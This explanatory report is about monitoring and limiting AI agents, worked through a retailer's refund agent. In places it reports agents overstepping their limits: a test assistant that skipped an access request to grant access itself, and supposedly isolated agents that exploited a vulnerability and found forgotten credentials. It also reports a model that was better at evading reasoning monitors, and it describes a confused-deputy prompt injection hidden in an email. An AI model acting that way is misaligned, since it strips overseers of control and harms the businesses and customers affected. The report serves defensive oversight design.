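Monitors generally do worse on longer runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had language models grade each step taken by tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy was 4 to 13 percentage points lower on individual steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first error. The models often overlooked small factual errors or policy breaches buried in a long text. A version of Gemini that reasoned before answering lost much less accuracy than one that didn't, so some of the loss may be avoidable at extra cost.

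Methods for finding the faulty step in a failed run have continued to improve. *DeFA* (2026) introduced a method that found the decisive step in 52.7% of the runs in the Who&When benchmark, using nearly nine model calls per run. Its accuracy was lower on longer runs, at 45.8% for runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130. These figures apply to investigating known failures, not to raising alerts.

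*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitoring more directly, with seven monitors and agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short sessions did not predict this. The average across all seven declined smoothly, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. A company therefore has to test its chosen monitor on sessions as long as those its own agents run.

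The same study also built transcripts that contained no evidence of whether the agent had done anything wrong. Monitors that saw one such transcript could do no better than chance, and they scored about 50% at every length. The refund agent's trace has a similar gap, because it doesn't show whether the lamp was really broken. Improving the monitor wouldn't fix that, but a photograph of the lamp might.

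Long inputs cause problems for probes too. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. A 30-token hidden instruction in a 30,000-token history is only a thousandth of the tokens, so it hardly changes that average. They used the highest-scoring tokens instead, which helped considerably. Training on long inputs also worked but cost more than ten times as much.

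### Many agents at once

The evidence on groups of agents is weaker. In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues describe failures that arise between agents. Agents can flood each other with messages, hand a task back and forth endlessly, or stop because each wrongly treats the work as finished. One agent can also pass on permissions that another shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary log-based detection is inadequate for some of these failures, but they don't measure how often monitors miss them.

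The retailer could run into this with two refund agents. A customer emails twice about the same lamp, a different agent handles each email, and both pay £40 at nearly the same moment. Each trace looks correct because neither agent could see the other's refund when it checked the order. Only a monitor that compares refunds by order number would find the breach of the one-refund rule. With ten agents there are 45 pairs that might interfere, and with 100 there are 4,950. A monitor has to look for what agents share, such as orders, files and accounts, because comparing every pair of traces is impractical.

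### More capable models

Better models can make better monitors but can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that in some tests its newest model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning.

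A stronger monitor may not make up for this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If a badly laid-out order page leads the refund agent to misread the price, a reviewer built on an equally capable model might misread it too. The paper tested models on knowledge and reasoning, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to monitoring agents.

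Model upgrades also make old measurements less useful. OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence behind its confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The retailer could find that its supplier has replaced the agent's model, the monitor's model or both since the 80% recall was measured last spring.

Of the four problems, cost has been measured most firmly, though mainly by AI companies and mostly for chat. Several groups have measured how longer runs affect accuracy, but the claim that groups of agents and stronger models are harder to monitor still rests largely on argument and companies' own statements. The arithmetic of alerts is certain, but a company can apply it only if it knows how often its own agents do harm. On speed, OpenAI has published its check intervals and one live detection time. Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on what an agent can do in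 360 actions.

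## Should limits on an agent come before monitoring?

If 360 actions between reviews are too many, a company can review its agents more often or restrict what they can do in the meantime. Security specialists disagree about which to rely on first.

A rule that blocks refunds above £200 could be called both a monitor and a limit. In this dispute, "limits" are controls that apply before an action takes effect, and "monitoring" means detecting an action afterwards and responding to it.

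### The two positions

Companies that sell monitoring tools tend to treat observability as the foundation. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* calls for turning it from a supporting function into "a foundational control layer". Roy Katmor heads Orchid Security, which sells tools for tracking agents' identities and access. In Biometric Update's *Identity control plane emerges as next battleground for AI agents*, he argues that a company can't govern an agent if it can't see who delegated authority to it.

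Neither statement is a call for broad permissions, and Orchid's product also applies least privilege. Supporters of a full monitoring-first approach need two more arguments to justify it.

The first objection is that nobody can specify an agent's task fully in advance. NIST's concept paper of February 2026 gives this some support. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, agents may change their behaviour as they gather information, which makes least privilege harder to apply. The second objection is that tight limits make agents useless. If the refund agent can open only the order number quoted in an email, it can't help a customer who has lost hers. Even Apelblat, who favours limits, thinks that reviewing thousands of low-level permissions doesn't scale (*The role of intent in securing AI agents*).

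The argument for putting limits first is that some actions do all their damage at once, and a monitor may miss them or report them too late. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* states that "visibility alone does not control behavior". AWS adds that agents work faster and at greater scale than people, so an agent with excessive privileges can do more damage.

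This side has commercial interests too. AWS and Apelblat's company, Token Security, both sell access controls. NIST sells neither kind of product, and its recent guidance on agent identity puts limits first.

### How the limits work

A company can restrict an agent at several points between the model's decision and its effect. Here is how the retailer could do so for the £40 refund.

1. The agent logs in under its own account. Many organisations still use static keys, as the Cloud Security Alliance found. With such a key, SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* explains, the log shows that a service account called the payment system but not whose request led to the call.
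2. The agent's authority is traceable to a person. A standard called OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent act on someone's behalf while the record keeps both identities. The retailer could also attach the customer's case number, so that an investigator could trace the refund to the case and to the manager responsible for the agent.
3. The credential expires quickly. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it, and that such tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the token expires when the case closes, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it.
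4. A separate program checks each action against fixed rules. It asks whether the case is open, whether the order belongs to this customer, whether the amount exceeds the price paid and whether the shop has already refunded the order. Another standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a request name one action on one resource, such as a £40 refund on order 4471.
5. A spending cap limits the total. The payment service should keep the count for all agents together, because otherwise ten agents would have ten caps.
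6. Isolation limits what the agent can reach. Besides a list of approved connections, the October practices recommend single-use infrastructure and a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The refund agent could run in a container that reaches only the order, payment and email services, and that the retailer's software deletes after each case.
7. A person approves the riskiest actions. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends that high-risk approvals require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check. The approval should cover only what the person saw.

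NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, as Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done. The retailer should therefore leave routine refunds to the fixed rules and ask a person to approve only a few refunds.

### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST set out ten principles for these controls in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). The post presents them as a starting point for systems that manage agents' identities, and they cover both businesses and consumers.

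As Biometric Update summarises them, the tenets require each agent to have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved as the stakes rise. Permission to act should be separate from the agent's decision to act, so the model can request a £400 refund but can't authorise one. The system should also keep a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

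The last requirement shows that NIST doesn't treat limits as a replacement for records. NIST also says that the model's own "guardrails alone are insufficient". How strictly an organisation applies the tenets should depend on the agent's transactions, tools, data and environment. It could apply them less strictly to an agent that only sorts emails than to one that pays refunds.

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. One weak point is delegation between agents. If the refund agent asks a separate payments agent to send the money, the payment service may see only the payments agent's credential, without the case or the limits that applied to the original request. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the authorisation vendor Permit.io, describes this problem and says existing standards handle a single handover reasonably well.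 NIST mentions a specification, Transaction Tokens, meant to carry such limits along the chain of delegation.

Consumers' own agents are another problem, because a shop may be unable to tell a customer from her agent if she has given it her password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working on credentials that link an agent to its user, but that work is at an early stage.

The NIST project behind the tenets will produce a practice guide with worked examples. It is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the tenets, said standards are normally much more mature when such work begins. The retailer can't wait for the guide and the standards to be finished, but it doesn't need to, because its agent has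 only three tools and one owner, and existing standards probably cover most of what it needs.

### The confused deputy

An agent with the right permissions can still use them for the wrong person. In a confused-deputy attack, an attacker tricks a trusted program into doing something that the program is allowed to do but the attacker isn't.

Suppose a customer emails about her own lamp, order 4471, and hides an instruction in the message to refund order 5120 to her own gift card. She has no authority over order 5120, but the agent does because it handles requests about any recent order. If the payment service checks only whether the agent may issue refunds, this refund will pass the check.

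Withdrawing the permission would stop both the attack and the agent's legitimate work. The service needs a narrower check of whether this agent, acting on this customer's case, may refund this order to this card. Biometric Update reports that NIST's solution combines four of its principles, and the example shows why one wouldn't be enough.

- Delegation links the request to the customer's case, so the service can see that order 5120 has nothing to do with it.
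- Least privilege limits the agent to the orders in that case.
- Policy separation keeps the rules outside the model, where the text of an email can't change them.
- Deterministic decisions give the same answer to the same request every time. An attacker can't get a different one by rewording the email, as she might if a second language model made the decision.

The link between customer and case also has to come from a reliable source. If the model fills in the customer's identity from the email, the attacker can claim to own order 5120. The retailer should take the identity from a signed-in session instead.

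An agent can misuse its authority even when no one is attacking it. In a test that Biometric Update describes, an assistant was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

Permissions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Biometric Update's *AI agents operating continuously at machine speed are breaking human-centric IAM* cites a KuppingerCole report, commissioned by the identity vendor Ping Identity, that describes agents combining legitimate permissions in ways that bypass controls. The refund agent, for example, is allowed to look up any order and send email, so it could email one customer's address to another.

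Even a perfect authority check would approve a refund to a customer who falsely claims her own lamp was broken. Preventing that refund requires either evidence about the lamp or a monitor that flags her six reports of broken lamps this year.

### What a cap is worth

A larger American shop might use the same kind of agent. In this example, the agent starts issuing two wrong $80 refunds a minute after a faulty update, which adds up to $9,600 an hour. The shop can't recover the money, and someone stops the agent as soon as they notice the fault.

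| Cap on refunds | Time until someone notices | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | $28,800 |
| None | 15 minutes | $2,400 |
| $1,000 an hour | 3 hours | $3,000 |
| $1,000 an hour | 15 minutes | $1,000 |

The last two figures are upper limits. Twelve refunds come to $960 and a thirteenth would exceed the cap, so the actual losses would be $2,880 and $960. The cap should apply to any 60-minute period. If it reset on the hour, a fault that ran from 10:50 to 13:50 would fall in four clock hours and could cost $3,840.

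Without a cap, the shop would have to stop the agent within 19 minutes, at any hour of the day or night, to keep the loss to $3,000. Most organisations in EMA's survey said they needed hours. The cap limits the loss even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

The cap can also speed up detection. The agent would reach it after about six minutes, and the payment service would then start rejecting refunds. A rejected refund is a much clearer warning than an unusual trace, and the service could alert someone at once.

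The cap has drawbacks, however. If a supplier sends the shop a bad batch of lamps, honest refunds could exceed $1,000 an hour, and some customers would have to wait until a manager raised the cap. A cap also doesn't prevent slow losses. Suppose honest refunds average $600 an hour and the agent adds one wrong refund of $80 every hour. The total stays well below the cap, but after 30 days the shop has lost $57,600, twice as much as in the three-hour case. Only a check on individual refunds or a monitor that compares them with the orders would find that fault.

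### When is monitoring enough?

Suppose the agent emails one customer's name, address and order history to a stranger. A monitor that detected this a second later couldn't undo the disclosure. A cap of ten emails an hour wouldn't prevent it either, because a single email is enough to cause the harm.

The shop could prevent this particular mistake by not letting the agent choose who receives an email. The email tool would send replies only to the customer in the open case, and the agent could read only that customer's orders. If those limits failed, detection would still let the shop warn the customer, meet its legal duty to report the breach and stop further emails, but it would not undo the disclosure.

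The two cases differ in how quickly harm builds up and whether anyone can reverse it. For harm that accumulates steadily, a simple formula gives what remains:

remaining harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to respond) × share that nobody can reverse

The harm in the formula can't fall below that of the first action, which happens before monitoring can detect it. If that action is serious and irreversible, even immediate detection comes too late. Monitoring alone is therefore enough only where the harm is reversible and builds up slowly enough for the organisation to detect it and respond.

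Monitoring is enough only when harm is both slow and reversible. A shop can cancel store credit that its agent granted by mistake, but only until the customer spends it, so reversible harm can become permanent before anyone acts on an alert. When harm is slow but irreversible, everything lost before detection stays lost. A company may decide to tolerate small losses of that kind, as shops tolerate some theft, but it has not prevented them.

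| Action by the refund agent | Can the shop reverse it? | How quickly does harm build up? | Is monitoring alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an email in the wrong folder | Yes | Slowly | Yes, if someone checks the folders |
| Grant store credit by mistake | Until the customer spends it | Usually over hours or days | Yes, if detection and cancellation come first |
| Refund the wrong card | Often not | $160 a minute in the example | No; check each refund and cap the total |
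| Send a customer's data to a stranger | No | At once | No; restrict the data and the recipient |

The rule also depends on the monitor detecting the harm. The retailer's monitor caught 64% of bad refunds. If its errors were independent, the monitor would miss all five bad refunds caused by a single fault only 0.6% of the time, whereas with the same recall for disclosures it would miss a single disclosure 36% of the time. But a monitor that misses one bad refund will probably miss similar ones, so repetition helps less than this calculation suggests.

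The workflow tests by Wang, Pei and colleagues fit the rule, since even perfect detection came too late for some irreversible actions.

### Can limits leave an agent useful?

The argument that nobody can specify tasks in advance is strongest against permissions that an administrator sets once and rarely changes. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* accepts that a task may need broad access but proposes granting it for that task alone and only while it runs. For example, an agent reconciling two ledgers could read both until it finished, then lose access. This shortens the period in which something can go wrong, although an agent with broad access can still do a lot of harm while the task runs.

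Apelblat proposes tying an agent's permissions to what it is trying to accomplish. Two agents might use the same cloud service, but one would be allowed only to observe and the other to make changes. It is difficult to decide who should state the purpose. If the model supplies it, a hidden instruction that changes the model's goal could also change the stated purpose. A purpose taken from the customer's case would be harder to manipulate.

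An organisation can also start with narrow limits and widen them later. US and allied security agencies recommend starting with controlled deployments and limited access to sensitive resources, according to Apostolu's *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*. Apostolu works for Okta, which sells identity management. Records of rejected requests would show the retailer which limits block legitimate work. If the agent often fails to help customers who have lost their order numbers, the retailer could let it search by the signed-in customer's name.

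A company can restrict an agent it doesn't know about by putting limits on the things agents act on. A cap in the payment service, for example, applies to both the refund agent and the marketing department's unknown credit-issuing agent, if both use that service. To set such limits, the company needs to know where its money and data are, which is usually easier than finding every agent. The claim that nobody can restrict what they can't see is still partly right, because a company can't give an unknown agent an identity, an owner or an expiry date.

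### Limits fail too

Supporters of monitoring can reply that limits also fail, and that only monitoring reveals these failures. The first claim is clearly true. NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* recounts how OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did both in July.

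It doesn't follow that monitoring can replace limits. Suppose an agent tries to send customers' data to strangers 100 times. The limits block 95 attempts, and a monitor with 64% recall notices about three of the five that succeed. Without the limits, all 100 disclosures go through and the monitor notices 64. It would find far more disclosures in the second case only because there were far more to find. (These numbers are invented, and a highly capable agent that got past the limits might get past the monitor too.)

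The better argument for monitoring is that a limit can stop working unnoticed. If a software update removes the hourly cap on refunds, for example, nobody learns that the cap has gone until a fault pushes refunds above it.

The retailer can look for such failures by comparing the checking program's record of approved refunds with the payment service's record of paid refunds. If a payment has no matching approval, something bypassed the check. If approved refunds exceeded $1,000 in any hour, the cap failed. Legitimate refunds should pass both tests, so these alerts would produce few of the false alarms that overwhelm a monitor looking for suspicious behaviour in general.

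The comparison works only if the agent can't alter either record. Parnes recommends relying on logs that the receiving system creates and treating the agent's own account as a claim to check. The payment service's ledger meets that standard as long as the refund agent can't edit it.

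## How can an organisation test its own readiness?

The retailer compares its approved refunds with its paid ones to count the payments that bypassed its checks. Most published advice on readiness is less concrete and offers a maturity model, which describes the controls that belong to each of a series of ascending levels.

### Maturity models for agents

Some of these schemes grade a single agent. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* defines four scopes and illustrates them with a calendar assistant. In Scope 1, the assistant can only look up free times. In Scope 2, it proposes a meeting and sends the invitation once a person approves. In Scope 3, a person asks for a meeting and the assistant books it without further approval. In Scope 4, it reads the notes of a finished meeting, finds that six people agreed to meet again, and books a slot without being asked.

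AWS lists controls for each scope. It advises organisations to start in Scope 1 or 2 and advance as their confidence and security capabilities grow, but gives no way to measure either. The scopes can also be hard to apply. For example, the refund agent pays without approval, which fits Scope 3, but it starts work whenever an email arrives, which is closer to Scope 4.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) has similar levels but sets numerical requirements for moving between them. An Intern agent only reads and reports. A Junior agent acts after a person approves. A Senior agent acts within limits, for example by processing refunds, and notifies people afterwards. A Principal agent runs its own domain. To move up a level, an agent has to pass five gates: performance, security validation, business value, incident record and sign-off by its owners. The table shows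 the main requirements.

| Promotion to | Time at the level below | Accuracy | Security checks | Critical incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | Not set | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | None |
| Senior | 4 weeks | Over 95% | The same, plus a penetration test | None |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Over 99% | The same, plus adversarial testing | None |

A Principal agent that causes a significant incident loses its level automatically.

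Other models grade the organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) has five levels in each of twelve categories, such as identity, monitoring and incident response. The levels have sample objectives, and the Alliance says that an organisation that meets one is "likely at or near" the corresponding level. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (Mogull, 2026) noted that the objectives had not yet been through public review.

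OWASP has published two schemes for assessing readiness. Its AI Maturity Assessment covers AI work in general and has three levels. An organisation can assess its level with a light questionnaire or an audit of evidence, according to Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment*. The newer Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model covers agents specifically. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes it as a grid, with the type of agent on one axis, from shadow AI to custom agents, and four levels of governance on the other. If the governance is too weak for the agent, the organisation should add controls or reduce the agent's permissions. The retailer could reduce its agent's permissions in an afternoon by requiring a clerk's approval for every refund.

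### Do higher levels bring fewer incidents?

The Cloud Security Alliance offers only one anecdote as evidence for its agent framework. A healthcare IT team had a near-miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges, so it started its next agent at the Intern level and later promoted it to Junior. The team measured incident rates along the way, but the Cloud Security Alliance doesn't report them.

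Data on organisations' maturity levels can be scarce, even for older assessment models. OWASP's AI assessment builds on SAMM, its model for software security. SAMM's *Benchmark Report* uses data from only 30 assessments, mostly of multinationals.

Comparing incident rates between maturity levels would have the same problem as the surveys, because the most mature organisations would find more of their incidents and so could look the least safe.

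A related weakness is that an agent can pass the promotion gates when nobody is checking it properly. A Junior agent's accuracy is the share of its recommendations that people accept. Anthropic first said that Claude Code's users approve about 93% of permission prompts, and later said 97%. If the retailer's clerks approved an agent's proposals as readily, the agent could come close to the 95% gate or pass it without careful checking. The Alliance lists approval fatigue as a risk at this level.

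The 99% gate would not stop the refund agent either. With 50 bad refunds in 10,000 requests, it is 99.5% accurate.

An agent that nobody monitors will have no recorded incidents, even if it causes some. Even with perfect monitoring, eight weeks is a short trial, because an agent that causes a critical incident every 19 days on average still has about a 5% chance of getting through it without one.

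### Passing the checklist without being ready

Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* describes two organisations that both place themselves at OWASP's top level of governance. They occupy the same cell of the grid, although one relies on its own staff's word and the other has had independent testers attack its agents and has published the evidence. Saleme compares this difference to the one between the two types of report in SOC 2, a common audit of service companies. A Type I report describes how a company designed its controls, while a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period.

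The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks organisations using its self-assessment to score themselves no higher than Stage 2 of 5 for any capability they can't support with a document, policy or metric. This partly guards against wishful answers, but a policy document can exist without a working control.

On 27 June OpenAI had the alert, the on-call staff and the records, so it would have scored well on such a checklist, but it still let the test continue. An organisation can find this kind of weakness only by staging an incident and measuring the response.

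An organisation should also claim only what it has measured. In Saleme's example, a tester sends a payment service a crafted request and observes whether the service accepts or refuses it. This test doesn't establish that the service enforces its limit when the money moves. The retailer should therefore follow its test refunds through to the card.

The tests below cover the inventory, detection, response, the record and ownership, and each produces a number. The companies' figures are invented.

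### Estimating how many agents are unknown

A company can estimate how many agents it has missed by searching in two different ways. Suppose one team finds 120 agents in the company's telemetry. A separate team, without seeing that list, finds 90 in login credentials and suppliers' invoices. Sixty agents appear on both lists.

The telemetry search found 60 of the 90 agents on the credentials list, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the company's agents, there must be 180:

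estimated total = (120 × 90) ÷ 60 = 180

The two lists contained 150 different agents out of an estimated total of about 180, so about 30 were on neither list. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total is roughly 160 to 200, which means about 10 to 50 agents were missing. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that an agent on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. This is usually false. An agent that the IT department built will tend to have both telemetry and its own credentials, while one that marketing runs through an employee's personal account may have neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were another 50 agents that neither search could find, the formula would still give 180 when the true total was 230.

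The estimate can also be too high. This would happen if one team searched mainly servers and the other mainly laptops, because they would find few of the same agents. Poor matching has the same effect. If ten agents had different names on the two lists and nobody noticed, the overlap would fall to 50 and the estimate would rise to 216.

It helps to choose searches with different blind spots. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that scans two commercial observability products and automatically registers any AI system missing from the company's list. The scan could miss an agent that sends no data to those products, but the agent could still show up in the model supplier's bills.

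In this example, a company that used its telemetry search as its official register would list only two-thirds of its agents. The missing agents' capabilities matter more than their number. One unlisted agent that can make payments is a bigger problem than 30 that summarise meetings. A company with five agents can't estimate much from the overlap between the two searches, but it should still do both.

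### Planting violations

The retailer can measure detection by planting harmless violations and counting how many get caught. It could create dummy orders in the names of staff who have agreed to take part, then break the refund policy on those orders, sending the money to cards the retailer owns. One refund might be £400 for a £40 lamp, and another might send £40 to the wrong customer. The clerk who reads the alerts shouldn't know about the test, but a manager should, so that nobody closes the shop or calls the police.

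Emails with hidden instructions are a useful test of the agent, but they test the monitor poorly because an agent that ignores the instructions commits no violation for the monitor to catch. The tester should therefore also issue some forbidden refunds directly under the agent's account and create the traces that the agent would have left.

A planted violation counts as caught only when a person recognises it as a problem, and the time until then directly measures time to detect. The retailer should also spread the violations across all its runs, including the 20% that its monitor never reads. If the monitor performs as the earlier figures suggest, it will flag about 19 of 30 violations.

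Catching all 30 planted violations is encouraging, but a monitor that misses 10% of violations would still do so about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). For *n* planted violations, the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Violations planted, all of them caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
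| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits apply only to violations like the ones planted. If the 30 consist of ten oversized refunds, ten refunds to the wrong customer and ten data disclosures, the miss rate for each type could still be as high as 26% even if the monitor catches all 30. The person who built the monitor will tend to plant the violations it was built to catch, so someone else should choose them, preferably an outsider.

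A score of 24 out of 30 would be a bad result if the supplier had promised 95% recall. The true recall could be anywhere from 61% to 92%, which makes 95% hard to believe. Even one missed disclosure of customers' data is bad, because nobody can reverse it. The retailer should also count false alerts during the test, because a monitor that flags every refund would get full marks on recall.

The Alliance's framework requires a penetration test, but not adversarial testing, before an agent is promoted to Senior. A refund agent could therefore start sending money to customers before anyone had tested it with an instruction hidden in an email.

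### Timing the response

A response drill starts with a realistic test alert, sent without warning to the staff on duty, and ends when the agent's credentials no longer work. The October practices include such drills, according to the National Law Review. A Sunday drill at the larger American organisation might go as follows.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The monitor raises the test alert |
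| 03:04 | The paging system rings the analyst on call |
| 03:21 | The analyst answers the third call |
| 03:33 | She works out which account the agent uses |
| 03:37 | She disables the account |
| 03:52 | The agent's last access token expires, and the payment service rejects a test request |

The drill took 52 minutes. Timing should continue until a harmless request with the old access token fails, because disabling an account doesn't always cancel tokens already issued. At $160 a minute, the faulty agent would have paid out $8,320 in those 52 minutes if the shop had no cap on refunds. The shop clearly failed the drill, because it had only about 19 minutes for detection and response together to keep the loss to $3,000.

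The organisation can also use the step-by-step times to decide what to fix. The Cloud Security Alliance requires a kill switch that works in under a second. Such a switch could save up to 19 of the 52 minutes: the four spent disabling the account and the 15 spent waiting for the token. The other 33 minutes were spent reaching the analyst and finding the account. Putting the account's name on the alert would remove 12 of them.

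The result of a single drill depends mostly on who was on call. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* recommends testing kill switches and recovery plans every quarter. An organisation should look at its slowest drill as well as its average, because a real fault may happen under similar conditions. It should also check whether the drill stopped any other systems, in case the agent shared its account with one of them.

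### Checking the record against other logs

The retailer can check whether its traces are complete by comparing them with a log that the agent can't write to, such as the payment service's ledger for refunds or the mail server's log for emails. The comparison should match the trace ID, order and amount, and allow for payments that settle a day late.

Say the ledger has 1,000 refunds under the agent's account in one week.

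| Result | Number | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger and trace agree | 988 | – |
| Refund in the ledger without a trace | 9 | Sampling, a broken recorder, an unlisted second agent, stolen credentials |
| Amounts differ | 3 | A partial refund, a software error, an altered trace |
| Refund in a trace but not in the ledger | 4 | A failed payment that the agent took for a success |

The retailer needs to explain the 12 refunds in the second and third rows, even though the match rate is 98.8%. If it can trace all nine missing records to an outage on Tuesday, it has a maintenance problem. Even one refund that nobody can explain is a bad result, because a refund made with stolen credentials would look the same.

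The comparison is reliable only if the agent cannot change the ledger. A tester can check this by using the agent's credentials to try to edit or delete a marked entry. The attempt should fail and raise an alert.

Complete records can still be useless for finding a fault. The £400 refund would be among the 988, because the ledger and the trace show the same wrong amount. The retailer could give an engineer the traces of ten planted violations, without telling her the causes, and count how many she finds in an hour. If she finds only two, the traces probably lack the text of the emails and tool results.

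### Who answers at night?

Many organisations in the surveys had no clear owner for their agents, and an organisation chart can hide this. A better test is to pick ten agents at random from the inventory and separately ask someone in security, someone in IT and someone in the business who they would ring about each one at three in the morning. The last step is to ring the people they name.

An agent passes if all three give the same name, the named person answers, and that person can switch the agent off without asking anyone. Typical failures would be an answer such as "the platform team", the name of an employee who has left, or two managers who each name the other. If four of the ten agents pass, the other six would probably take longer to switch off in a real incident than in the drill, because someone has usually arranged for a person to be on call during a drill.

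### How much testing does an agent need?

Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, thinks security measures should suit an organisation's maturity. She told Help Net Security there is "no need to implement agent tracing and telemetry" while an organisation is just starting to integrate language models. Cisco owns Splunk, which sells that kind of telemetry, so she isn't arguing for her employer's products.

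A company whose staff only use a chatbot to draft letters has no agent runs to trace, so money for tracing would be better spent elsewhere.

The case against her view is that an organisation's stage is a poor guide to what its agents can do. A small shop's first AI project may be a refund agent, which can lose the shop money on the first day. A beginner may also already have agents it doesn't know about, and it can't recreate runs it failed to record. AWS asks for activity logs and monitoring even in Scope 1, where an agent can only read, and the Alliance includes structured logging in the basic controls for Intern agents.

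The agent's authority is therefore a better basis for deciding what to test than the organisation's size or experience. AWS similarly matches the rigour of controls to a system's autonomy. OWASP's grid is less suitable because its axis for agents depends mostly on how they were built. A refund agent from a low-code platform and one the retailer programmed itself would be in different columns, though both could pay out the same £400.

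Markovic describes how the bank Bradesco sorts its AI projects before they start. The bank uses a classification tree to sort them by whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers has a risk level and a set of controls. The retailer could choose its tests the same way, running more of them where harm is fast or irreversible.

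| What the agent can do | Suitable tests |
|---|---|
| Read public information and draft text for a person | Include it in the inventory and name an owner |
| Read customers' data | Also compare its traces with the database's access log |
| Make changes that someone can reverse, such as granting store credit | Also plant violations and run drills in working hours |
| Pay money or send data to outsiders | Also run drills at night, and check that limits block planted violations before they take effect |

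Even a small shop can manage the last row. At ten minutes each, 30 planted refunds take five hours, and the rest might take another day. The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes the agent's tools, permissions or instructions, or when its supplier replaces the model. If the agent does badly, the shop can take away its authority to pay until the results improve.
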